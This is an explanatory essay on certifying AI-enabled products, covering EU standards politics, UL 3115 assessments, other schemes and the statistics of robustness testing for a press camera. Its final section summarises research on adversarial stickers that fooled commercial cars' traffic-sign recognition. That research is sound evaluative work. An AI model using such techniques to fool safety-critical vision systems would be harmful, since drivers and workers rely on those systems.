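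A contract can make a standard binding without involving the state unless something goes wrong. A car company can require every press camera it buys to conform to a named standard, and a maker whose camera does not conform has broken the contract. A maker can also bind itself without noticing. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for the sale of goods, a description that forms part of the bargain counts as a warranty. A maker that sells its camera as conforming to a standard may therefore owe damages if the camera does not conform, even if nobody asked for conformity.

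Insurers can give businesses a financial reason to follow a standard. FM, a large insurer of commercial property, recommends equipment approved by its own certifier, FM Approvals, to the businesses it insures. A factory owner can still buy other equipment, but an insurer may charge more for the extra risk or decline to cover it.

When someone is hurt and sues for negligence, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. In many states, breaking a safety law can be enough to establish negligence. A voluntary standard usually counts for less. The jury can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done and weigh it against other evidence.

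Meeting the standard is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners at the time did not supply radios, but the court held that a whole trade can lag behind what reasonable care requires. By the same reasoning, a press maker whose camera passed every test in a standard could still lose in court if a careful maker would also have tested it with grey gloves.

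### Who can read the text

Laws are free to read, but standards bodies sell their documents to finance part of their work. A press operator who wanted to know what EN 18286 requires of the company that makes the camera would have to buy the standard. This is awkward when a standard has legal effect, and Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal texts online, has challenged the practice in the United States and Europe.

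In March 2024 the non-profit Public.Resource.Org won a case at the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones it had requested. In the United States, a federal appeals court had decided in 2023 that the organisation's non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law did not infringe copyright.

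The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that are part of EU law, but argues that they become part of it only when the Official Journal cites them. On this reading, the public has no right to a free copy of EN 18286 until it is cited. The distinction is legally defensible because an uncited standard creates no presumption of conformity, but it means that free access comes after the content has been settled. During the public enquiry, when a comment could still change a test, people depend on their national standards body for the draft. The committee keeps its working papers and minutes private.

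### The dispute over private committees

Someone has to decide how often a press camera may fail to detect a hand before its robustness is no longer "appropriate". A stricter limit may make the camera more expensive and stop the press needlessly more often, so the choice determines how much risk press operators bear to save their employers money. Engineers can measure the miss rate, but they cannot tell from measurement alone which rate is acceptable. If a robustness standard sets a limit, JTC 21 will have made that choice.

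Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, objects to leaving such choices to a committee whose members and minutes are not public. It complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to disclose who the experts work for, which clients the consultants among them represent, and what the working groups discuss. It also wanted a better balance of interests, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

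The objection is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU has long used harmonised standards and the CE marking for product safety, but had never used them to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Standards committees are used to deciding how quickly a press must stop, but they have much less experience deciding what counts as unfair treatment by software that ranks job applicants, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

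Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about who sits on the committee, JTC 21. In questions put to the European Commission (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 participants, more than half of them from companies or consultancies, 16 percent from academia and 9 percent from civil society. The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that in a survey by JTC 21, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. But according to ETUC, only 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, and nobody can guarantee that they were representative. The two counts also group people differently, so a self-employed consultant might be corporate in the first and independent in the second. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

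The Commission had earlier told the group that it was not responsible for the standards' content or how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with rulings that require the Commission to monitor the work in detail. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission acknowledged that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content is a matter for the standards bodies. It also pointed to its funding for including other groups, which averages €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation, and covers all their standards work, including AI. It conceded that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

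The Commission's main argument against expert-group rules was that they required members to have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, that requirement would exclude the companies that build AI, and with them much of the technical knowledge. This is a good reason to let industry experts take part, but a weak reason to keep their employers secret, because the committee could publish experts' affiliations without excluding them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. That concern makes sense for draft texts, which the two bodies will later sell, but it is harder to see how publishing a list of names and employers would reduce their sales.

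Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve more of civil society. She also suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open about their procedures.

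The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the finding does not show that the standards will protect people well or that the committee is balanced. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that is missing from the official minutes still should not reveal who else took part or whom those people work for.

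## What does a certification body examine?

The American certifier UL Solutions published UL 3115, its criteria for AI-based products, on 31 October 2025 and launched a certification service three days later (UL Solutions, 2025). It issued the first two certificates in March 2026. The company has explained which subjects its assessors examine and in what order, but has said much less about what a product must achieve to pass.

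### Why UL 3115 is not a UL Standard

UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, UL's term for safety criteria it writes for new technologies that no UL Standard covers yet. According to UL's *Product Glossary*, UL LLC owns the content of its Outlines, which are not consensus documents. UL Standards come from a separate non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), which seeks the "input, debate, and vote" of a technical committee before publishing a standard. ULSE's procedures (2025) also allow appeals, for example against a committee decision that would make a standard conflict with national installation codes.

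If UL 3115 were a UL Standard, someone could propose a test with gloved hands and the committee would have to vote on it. As long as it is an Outline, UL Solutions decides which tests to include. In *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview that UL Solutions published in May, its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that being able to update an Outline quickly is a big advantage in a field that moves as fast as AI. The delays to the European standards support his point, although an Outline is quick partly because nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

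UL 3115 may become a consensus standard. ULSE scheduled the first meeting of a new technical committee for 9 June 2026, and staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) planned to attend, according to CPSC's *UL 3115* (2026). In July, UL Solutions' *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026) still described UL 3115 as an Outline. UL 3300, which covers service, education and entertainment robots, also began as an Outline. UL announced that its non-profit affiliate would use it as the "seed document" for a consensus standard, which CPSC's *UL Technical Committee 3300 (TC 3300)* (2024) describes as recently published.

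### What the criteria cover

UL 3115 is meant for use alongside the standards for particular kinds of product, so a press camera would still have to meet the machinery standards. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples of AI-enabled products ranging from circuit breakers and heating controls to customer-service chatbots. It sorts the criteria into three "pillars". The last column of the table gives an example for the press.

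| Pillar | Subjects | A question about the press camera |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Robustness and reliability, risk management, quality management, functional safety of AI | Does it still detect hands with oil on the lens? |
| Ethical | Fairness and bias, data privacy and protection | Does it detect dark and light skin equally well? |
| Governance | Data collection and analysis, documentation and reporting, life cycle management | Who checks a new version before release? |

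Robustness belongs to the technical pillar. "Control oversight", UL Solutions' term for roughly the same thing as human oversight, belongs to the ethical and governance pillars. Transparency and explainability are part of all three.

Control oversight is, a little surprisingly, missing from the technical pillar. On a press, it is partly a matter of governance, such as who may switch off the camera and whether the instructions explain the warning lamp. But whether the stop button halts the ram in time is an engineering question, answered by measuring the stopping time in milliseconds. An assessor can still ask for that measurement under this classification, and the assessment includes a review of the override controls. But the classification suggests that the criteria treat control largely as a matter of responsibilities and design principles.

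A document that applies to both chatbots and circuit breakers is unlikely to specify how often a product may fail to detect a hand. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* describes the assessment as checking whether a product has "appropriate safety measures" for its intended use and risk profile. "Appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as in Article 15 of the AI Act, so someone has to set a numerical limit for each product or approve the product without one.

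### From scope to decision

The assessment has up to six stages. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), the contract for the service, adds details about what the maker has to supply.

The maker and UL Solutions first agree on the scope, the intended use and the functions that rely on AI. For the press camera, they would have to decide whether the assessment covers only hand detection or also the warning lamp, and which gloves and lighting count as normal use. These decisions limit what the later stages can find. If the intended use excludes gloves, a camera that never detects a gloved hand could still pass.

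UL Solutions then sets the boundaries of the evaluation and, under the contract, alone identifies the requirements. It can write new ones if none exist for the product. The contract covers "software or other digital product" and rules out certification of a separate product that incorporates it. A certificate for the camera's software would therefore not certify the press, including the brake that has to stop the ram. By contrast, the certifier of Altendorf's table saw certified the whole machine.

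The third stage is a review of the product and its user interface, including, where relevant, the controls that let a person override the AI. The maker may have to demonstrate how the product performs. An assessor could then watch an operator press the stop button and see the ram halt, which is better evidence than a sentence in a manual. But if the maker chooses the conditions, the demonstration may leave out the difficult cases, such as an operator who is looking away when they have to react. The public documents do not specify whether the assessor ever operates the controls or times the response.

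Next, the assessor examines how the maker manages quality and risk. The assessor mostly reads records, although UL Solutions can also visit the maker's sites, interview qualified staff and inspect equipment and data. A good risk file for the press camera would list grey gloves as a hazard, describe what the maker did about them and name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

The fifth stage matters most for robustness. The assessor reviews "design and testing evidence", including cybersecurity evidence where relevant. The wording implies that the maker has already run the tests and the assessor judges whether they were good enough. The contract also mentions code review, which can reveal faults in the ordinary software around the neural network but not in what the network has learned.

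At the end, the assessor reports its findings, may help the maker fix problems, and decides whether to certify. A successful maker receives an assessment report and a certificate valid for three years, subject to yearly surveillance. The maker must also keep a record of complaints and inform UL Solutions if it learns that the product could create a substantial hazard. If a press operator reported a near miss and the maker passed the report on, UL Solutions could learn about a weakness that did not appear in the original test evidence.

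### Does the certifier run its own tests?

When UL Solutions launched the service, it promised "testing and assessments" that would focus on robustness, among other properties. But in the interview six months later, Slone said the company was delivering these services "entirely through document review" and that "physical testing is not taking place". Customers submitted documents showing how they had built their systems.

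Later in the same interview, however, Slone said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions". Other accounts by the company suggest that the assessment involves more than paperwork. UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*, a case study of one of the first certificates, mentions "targeted technical examination" as well as a review of documents and processes. In July 2026 a vice president of the company told a forum in Seoul that the framework was designed to evaluate how AI systems behave in real-world operating conditions.

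Slone's statement about document review is probably the best guide to the service as it stood in May 2026. It is specific, it concerns current practice, and a company selling assessments has little reason to understate what it does. The other statements can be read as consistent with it. An assessor can evaluate behaviour by reading the maker's test results, and a "technical examination" might be a code review or a demonstration. UL Solutions does not appear to have published a description of any test it ran itself on a product certified to UL 3115.

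Document review can still find serious problems. Suppose the press maker submits results from 50,000 pictures and none of them shows a glove. A competent assessor would notice and could refuse to continue until the maker had tested the system on pictures with gloves. The assessor might also notice that every picture came from the factory that supplied the training data, in which case the system would probably perform worse in other factories than it did in the test.

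But an assessor who only reads documents relies more on the maker's honesty and competence than one who tests the product. If the maker's staff labelled some missed hands as correct detections, the report would overstate how well the camera on the press performs. The maker might also have tested one version of the network and shipped another by mistake. An assessor who tried the actual camera with a few dozen gloves could discover either problem. The IFA ran its own function tests on the table saw. Both the saw and a UL 3115 product can be described as independently certified, although the certifiers may have done very different work.

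### The first two certificates

UL Solutions (2026) announced the first certificates on 12 March. One went to the energy company Qcells for an AI-based "optimization agent" in its energy management system for data centres. The agent forecasts energy generation, demand and grid conditions, coordinates on-site power resources and advises operators. According to the announcement, the assessment confirmed that the technology stays reliable, transparent and well governed as operations become more autonomous.

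The announcement also calls the whole energy management system the certified product. North American Clean Energy's *Qcells Earns Industry’s First Certification for AI-Driven Data Center Operations* says the certificate covers an AI component within the system. A data centre operator should probably rely on this narrower description, because the forecasting agent could be excellent while a fault in another part of the system cuts the power.

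The other certificate went to Omniconn, a company in the United Arab Emirates, for version 4.0 of its smart building platform. The platform connects heating and cooling equipment, sensors, fire panels and other building systems. In the case study's example, the weather turns hot earlier than forecast and the sunny side of an office building warms faster than usual. The platform detects this and recommends more cooling there. The operator can approve, change or decline the recommendation.

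For this certificate, UL Solutions evaluated whether the platform:

- works reliably as the AI takes on more autonomy
- explains its output so that operators can understand it
- lets operators review, intervene in and override what the AI does
- has built-in governance controls that establish accountability
- has appropriate cybersecurity controls
- meets safety and performance considerations for integrated buildings

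The first and third points correspond to the claims of robustness and human control. Neither the announcement nor the case study gives a threshold, a test result or a failure rate for either claim. A buyer of the Qcells agent might want to know how large a forecasting error was acceptable and how the agent behaves when a meter sends false readings. For Omniconn, the missing figures include how often the platform makes a harmful recommendation and how quickly an operator can reverse an action. Without the operating conditions, a buyer also can't tell whether the evidence for an office building in a hot climate applies to a hospital in a cold one.

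Omniconn and UL Solutions do not explain publicly which of the platform's functions need an operator's approval. An operator who must approve each recommendation can reject a mistake before anything happens. But the case study also describes the platform as coordinating fire and safety signals and "initiating automated operating procedures". If such a procedure starts without approval, the operator has to notice a mistake and override it in time, which is much harder.

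The most specific result in the case study is that the assessment required Omniconn's teams, which already had safety practices, to document who owns decisions about AI risk and how they tell operators about the limits of each AI component. This is useful because an operator who knows when the forecasts are unreliable is more likely to question them. The evidence for this result is Omniconn's own description, published by UL Solutions, which Omniconn paid for the certificate. UL Solutions does not seem to have announced any further UL 3115 certificates by early December 2026.

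### What the UL mark asserts

A certified product can become eligible for a UL mark for AI safety. According to Slone, certification shows that a specific version of a product met defined requirements for a specific use at one point in time, and does not imply that the technology is free of risk. It is still a claim about a product, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee any specific AI system's safety or performance.

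The contract for the UL 3115 service is even more cautious. A customer's advertising may not imply that UL is "in any way endorsing or certifying the Product" or guaranteeing any aspect of it. This restriction is odd for a certification service and hard to reconcile with the company's announcement, which described the first certificates as "confirming trustworthy performance in mission-critical environments". The contract also leaves the maker responsible for design and testing, and limits UL's liability to the fees and expenses the customer paid.

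Buyers may also confuse the certificate with the same company's Marketing Claim Verification, which checks particular advertising claims about data privacy, the transparency of a model or the reproducibility of an algorithm. The company could verify a press maker's claim that its camera protects workers' privacy without anyone assessing whether the camera detects their hands.

### Two schemes that work differently

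The engineering association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, a scheme that concentrates on ethics and is based on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd*. The scheme certifies professionals as well as AI systems, so a company might advertise an employee's certificate even though the certification involved no assessment of the company's products. To certify a system, an assessor authorised by IEEE compares the organisation's evidence with the ethical criteria, and the resulting mark signifies that the system was judged to meet them.

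The four subjects of the IEEE criteria are transparency, accountability, privacy and bias, so robustness is not covered. An assessor could ask the press maker whether it explains the camera's limits to operators, who is responsible for an injury, and what happens to the video of people at work. The bias criteria might reveal that the camera misses dark-skinned hands more often, but a camera that missed everyone's hands equally often could still do well on them. An IEEE mark would therefore be weak evidence that the press is safe to work at, even if the assessor had applied every criterion strictly.

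NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated driving, runs an inspection laboratory called Halos. The ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States has accredited it under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. The laboratory examines how safely partners' products, such as sensors and vehicle control units, work with NVIDIA's platform. Its inspections draw on standards for functional safety, cybersecurity and AI in road vehicles. Passing an inspection indicates that the product met the laboratory's requirements for integration with the platform, but vehicle authorities remain responsible for approving the finished car.

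NVIDIA knows its own platform in detail, which gives Halos an advantage that an outside certifier would find hard to match. For example, a fault that appears only when a particular camera sends pictures to a particular chip may be easier for the chip's maker to find. But NVIDIA gains when more products run on its platform, so it lacks the independence from the product that the definition of a third party requires. Accreditation gives a car company some assurance that the laboratory is competent to do these inspections, but it does not remove NVIDIA's commercial interest in the outcome.

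### The argument for moving ahead of the law

Jennifer Scanlon, chief executive of UL Solutions, argues that makers need criteria now. She told Brady (2026), in *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*, that customers were "clamoring" for a standard they could follow, whether or not governments regulated AI. The company's engineers start by asking customers what worries them, then add hazards customers may have overlooked. They ask, for example, whether the training data is true and what human check comes at the end. Slone argues that technologies such as electricity and aviation became widespread only after credible oversight gave the public confidence.

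The argument has some force because companies already sell AI that influences power supplies and buildings, while the EU's requirements for AI in products will not apply until August 2028 and the European robustness standard is still a draft. Until then, products that don't get a UL 3115 assessment may often get no outside assessment. Even a review limited to documents forces a maker to write down its evidence and defend it to someone outside the company. If ULSE's committee turns the Outline into a consensus standard, experience from the early assessments could also improve the standard.

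But a buyer cannot see which requirements the product met, and reading the criteria would help only partly. UL's *What's New* lists UL 3115 on the website where UL sells its documents, so a factory owner can look for the text there. If the limits depend on each product's intended use, though, the owner cannot learn from the text which limits UL Solutions applied to this camera. That information is more likely to be in the assessment report, which goes to the maker. A large car company could refuse to buy presses until it had read the report, but the operator whose hand is under the ram has no such bargaining power.

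Makers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private, because detailed test results could help competitors copy the camera or help an attacker find pictures that fool it. Those reasons do not apply to a short public summary of the operating conditions, the limits the product had to meet, its measured error rates and who ran the tests. The IFA published the conditions it varied in its table saw tests, apparently without harm to the product. Publishing figures would also reward better engineering. At present, a camera that barely passes carries the same mark as one that misses a tenth as many hands, so the maker of the better camera gains little from the extra work.

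## How is robustness tested, and how much can a test show?

A buyer of the press camera needs to know what share of hands it misses and under what test conditions. ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, gives the usual definition of robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so an assessor has to narrow the claim to correct output over a stated set of input changes, within the stated operating conditions. For the press, that could mean detecting hands in four named types of glove, with up to a certain amount of oil on the lens, in any lighting between two measured levels.

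*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". "Of what" refers to the kind of performance that has to stay stable. For the press, the important figure is the miss rate, the share of hands present that the camera misses. The maker can lower the miss rate by letting the network report a hand on weaker evidence, but then false alarms stop the press more often. A claim of robustness should therefore give both the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the same evidence threshold.

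"To what" concerns the changes. They fall into four broad groups, which need different measures:

| Change | Example at the press | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | Gloves, oil on the lens, evening light | Miss rate with and without the change |
| Sensor fault | A dead strip of pixels, a frozen picture | Share of deliberately introduced faults after which the press still stops in time |
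| Unfamiliar situation | A type of tool that was not in the training pictures | Share of such scenes that the system flags as unfamiliar, and its miss rate in them |
| Deliberate attack | A glove with a printed pattern designed to fool the network | Share of attacks that succeed, with a limit on how much the attacker may change |

Most of these measures have a counterpart in the draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment. The comparison in the first row is informative only alongside the miss rate in ordinary conditions. Under the draft, a system can count as robust to a change if its performance drops by less than a threshold. A camera that misses one bare hand in ten and one gloved hand in ten shows no drop, so it would count as robust to gloves even though it misses too many hands for anyone to work near it safely.

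### How many hands the assessor has to show

To test natural variation, the assessor first lists the conditions in which the press will work and how common each one is. The assessor then draws trials at random from those conditions, so that gloves, dirt and dim light turn up about as often as they do in real work. In each trial, a realistic dummy hand enters the danger zone under the conditions drawn, and the assessor records whether the camera detects it in time. The assessor then counts the misses and calculates how high the true miss rate could still be.

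The calculation is necessary because a good result can be luck. A camera that misses one hand in 50,000 will get through 30,000 trials without a miss more than half the time. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n detections in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor finds the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate, and after 30,000 trials without a miss it is about 1 in 10,000.

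A miss does not have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. These are the numbers of trials that put the upper bound at 1 in 10,000:

| Misses allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 105,000 |

The 95 percent means that a camera whose true miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or worse has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It is easy to misread as the probability that this camera is good enough.

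The test also fails many good cameras. A camera that misses one hand in 20,000, half the rate the limit allows, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a miss. Even a camera with a tenth of the allowed miss rate fails about a quarter of the time. A maker that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a much better camera or a longer test that allows some misses, and both cost money.

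The assessor has to choose a row of the table before the test begins. If the assessor extends the test to 47,000 trials whenever the camera misses one hand in the first 30,000, a camera exactly at the limit has almost an 8 percent chance of passing instead of 5. Retakes raise the chance more. A maker that runs the 30,000-trial test ten times with the same inadequate camera has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once, and a certificate that mentions only the successful attempt would be quite misleading, even though it is accurate.

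### From hands to hours

Functional safety is measured in dangerous failures per hour. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of hours without a dangerous failure. Showing that a press has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, would take about 3 million hours of operation without one, or more than 340 years for a single press running day and night.

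An assessor can shorten the test considerably by counting hands instead of hours, because the camera's misses are dangerous only when a hand is under the moving ram. Suppose that happens once every hundred hours. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 then produces one dangerous failure per million hours, so 30,000 staged trials provide the same evidence about the network as 3 million hours on the factory floor. But this calculation depends on the estimate of how often hands stray under the ram. If tired workers on a faster line reach in once an hour, the same camera fails a hundred times as often, and the assessor would need 3 million staged trials to support the original claim.

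### How the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that trials are independent, which video frames can easily violate. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of film, and consecutive frames are nearly identical images of the same gloved hand under the same lamp. If the film contains 300 separate reaches into the press, the number of independent trials is closer to 300 than to 30,000, and the upper bound is around 1 in 100.

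A better unit is one whole reach, from the first frame that shows the hand to the last moment at which the press can still stop. The camera gets several chances during a reach, so its miss rate should be lower for reaches than for frames. But a network that misses a grey glove in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so multiplying the miss rates for frames does not give the miss rate for reaches. It would do so only if the misses were independent, and a network that missed one frame in a hundred would then miss three in a row only once in a million. Even whole reaches are not fully independent if they all come from the same factory.

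The trials also have to match the mix of conditions the product will meet in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Neither result applies to Germany, where there are about four cats to three dogs and the accuracy would be 90.7 percent.

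The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. Suppose the press camera misses 1 bare hand in 100,000 and 1 gloved hand in 1,000. If 1 percent of the hands in the test are gloved, the overall miss rate is about 1 in 50,000. In a factory where half the hands are gloved, the same camera misses about 1 in 2,000, or 25 times as many.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the description of the operating conditions. For a driverless train, the description would cover the weather, the track, signals and people nearby. Testers specify how common each condition is and how some conditions depend on others, as temperature depends on the season, and software computes the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can then draw a representative sample or reweight existing results. The method helps only if the probabilities are right, and a press maker may not know how many of its future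 customers use gloves. Reporting separate miss rates for bare and gloved hands would at least let each factory weight them by its own glove use.

The calculation also fails if the maker has already seen the test data. A network can do well on the test pictures because its developers trained it on them or kept adjusting it until it passed. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, include knowledge "in the heads of the involved engineers" among the ways test data can leak. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, including carefully assembled ones. Once a set is used to decide who gets a certificate, nobody can rule out that some of it has influenced the training.

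This creates a difficulty for standards, because the European Commission wants reproducible tests, and a test is easiest to reproduce when it uses a fixed set of pictures. A standard could instead specify how to collect the pictures and have each assessor collect new ones. Two assessors would then get slightly different results, but they could use statistics to estimate how large a difference to expect.

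### What the standards contribute

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is an overview and contains no requirements. Its workflow starts with a robustness goal and a way to measure it. The testers then plan the test, carry it out, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goal. The overview covers three types of method. Statistical methods measure performance on data, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods rely on observation and expert judgement, for example in field trials.

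If a system fails, the workflow returns to an earlier step, where the testers may change the goals or the metrics. This is sensible during development, when a team may discover that it measured the wrong thing, but in certification it could let a maker change the goals or metrics until the camera passes. According to the ISO report, test inputs are also unlikely to vary enough "to provide any guarantees on system performance".

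The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 is stricter and covers only statistical methods. The organisation that assesses a system must define the intended domain, choose the changes to test and justify its thresholds in writing. It must test changes separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, because a camera that detects gloved hands in good light and bare hands in dim light may still miss gloved hands in dim light. The system must meet a separate threshold in each part of the domain, so a low miss rate for bare hands cannot compensate for a high one for gloved hands. This protects workers who wear gloves, but it requires many more trials. Ten types of glove and four levels of lighting make 40 combinations, and 30,000 trials for each come to 1.2 million.

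The draft recommends another test when developers adapt a network to the chip it will run on. Such chips often store numbers with fewer digits, which can change the output. Test results from the maker's large computers may therefore not apply to the camera on the press. Once a system is in use, regular checks against the original thresholds must include data from its users. ISO lists the voting on the draft as closed, but the standard is still under development.

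For cameras, the closest European document is the draft prEN 18281, which went to public enquiry in March 2026. It defines about forty measures for computer vision, and CEN warns that no single one suits every task. Plain accuracy, for example, is unsuitable when the thing to be detected is rare. If only one frame in a thousand shows a hand, a camera that never detects anything is 99.9 percent accurate. For data this lopsided, the draft requires a correction, such as averaging the accuracy for frames with hands and frames without, which would give that camera a score of 50 percent, the same as guessing.

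The draft also covers what counts as a detection, which miss rates alone don't show. A network usually marks an object by drawing a box around it, and testers compare this box with one drawn by a person. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. For one of its measures, the draft gives 0.5 as the typical minimum for a match. On the press, a box around only the wrist half of a hand could reach 0.5 and count as correct, even though it leaves out the fingers, which are nearer the ram. If the control system uses the box to judge distance, it may stop the ram too late. An assessor would need a stricter rule, or could ignore the boxes and time the stop instead.

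CEN describes the measures as "point-in-time measurements" that do not by themselves guarantee stable performance elsewhere. The draft refers readers to the planned robustness standard for that wider assessment. Until the European standards are ready, makers can use a legally non-binding guide to robustness by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### The Austrian scheme

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz, sets out an approach to certifying machine learning. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, whose affiliations include both organisations, later reduced the statistical part to three elements. They argue that an assessor needs all three to judge whether a trained system works.

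The process begins with a precise definition of the application, written as a procedure for collecting one random example. For the press camera, it might specify the camera model, where it hangs, and how to pick a factory, a shift, a worker and a moment at random. Independent engineers who know about presses should be able to read the definition and agree on what belongs in the sample. The maker also needs minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks. Risk analysis in ordinary engineering often takes the likelihood of a failure as given, but here it sets a target likelihood that the network has to meet. Finally, someone tests the finished network on new random examples from the defined application.

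This approach lets makers train the network as they like, because only the test on the finished network counts. They may add artificial pictures or include far more gloves than appear in practice. Nessler and colleagues consider it a fallacy that a representative training set produces a fair or reliable system. They disagree here with the AI Act, which regulates training data as well as results. Their argument is convincing for average performance, but a test small enough to be affordable will miss rare failures. Knowledge of the training data can help find these. An assessor who knows that the training pictures contained no children's hands, for example, has a reason to check whether the network fails on them.

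Such a scheme would require much more than the document review that UL Solutions described in May 2026. A reviewer can check the maker's sampling plan and arithmetic, but someone also has to make sure that the maker had not already seen the test examples. The simplest way is for the assessor to collect them. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that the effort can be very large and call it inevitable in many applications. TÜV AUSTRIA, where Doms leads AI services, would gain business if regulators agreed, although this does not affect the mathematics.

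The scheme works best for a network that stays fixed after the test. It is also of little use if the application changes, for instance if the factory starts stamping shiny metal that reflects the workers' hands. Nessler and colleagues describe such shifts as an unsolved problem for certification.

### Who sets the pass mark

Like Article 15 of the AI Act, the two ISO documents give no figure for an acceptable miss rate. Under the draft of 24029-3, the organisation sets its own threshold in advance, based on the use case and "applicable good practices". A new kind of product may not have any such practices yet.

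In effect, the maker proposes a limit and the certifier accepts it, or the certifier sets one, as happened with Altendorf's saw. For a safety function on a machine, the required integrity level at least caps this limit. For other products, a strict certifier risks losing customers to a lenient one.

Tamponi and colleagues want standards for particular fields to fill this gap. General standards would supply shared terms, and standards for fields such as medicine or machinery would identify the relevant risks and suitable tests. A regularly updated collection of methods and benchmarks, open to contributions from makers, would keep the system current. The idea makes sense for presses, where engineers already have detailed standards for stopping distances. But the general standards are already late, and dozens of specialised ones would need many of the same experts.

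*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a more direct link to the law by defining acceptable risk as a number and then checking statistically that the system stays within it. Someone would still have to choose the limit, but the choice would be visible.

### Attacks on cars that people can buy

Random trials reveal little about deliberate attacks. If one picture in a billion fools the camera, random sampling will almost never find it, but an attacker can search for it. Someone with access to the network can calculate which small changes to a picture would most reduce its score for "hand", apply them and repeat. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, testers measure resistance by running such searches with a fixed limit on the changes and counting how often they succeed. The result applies only to the search methods used, and a better method may succeed where they failed. The planned European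 standards cover attacks mainly in a separate cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, which CEN sent to enquiry in May 2026.

Researchers have tried such attacks on traffic-sign recognition, which displays speed limits and stop signs to the driver. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers that fooled two publicly available networks and checked whether they also worked on the cars.

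The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign and applied them to a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network. They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

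In 28 of the 30 combinations the attack never worked. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car model, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original papers tested the methods on networks they were not designed for. The earlier results also predicted poorly which methods would work. The method with the highest original figure, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, while one with 18.9 percent was among the two that succeeded.

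With only three runs per combination, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63 percent, by the calculation used for the press. Wang and colleagues argue that each run gave the car many chances to detect the sign and that the results never varied. They add that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. That is a real practical difficulty, but the moments within one run are no more independent than neighbouring frames of video. The low overall rate is therefore better supported than the zero for any particular combination. The overall rate also applies only to these published methods, and an attacker who owned the car could keep trying.

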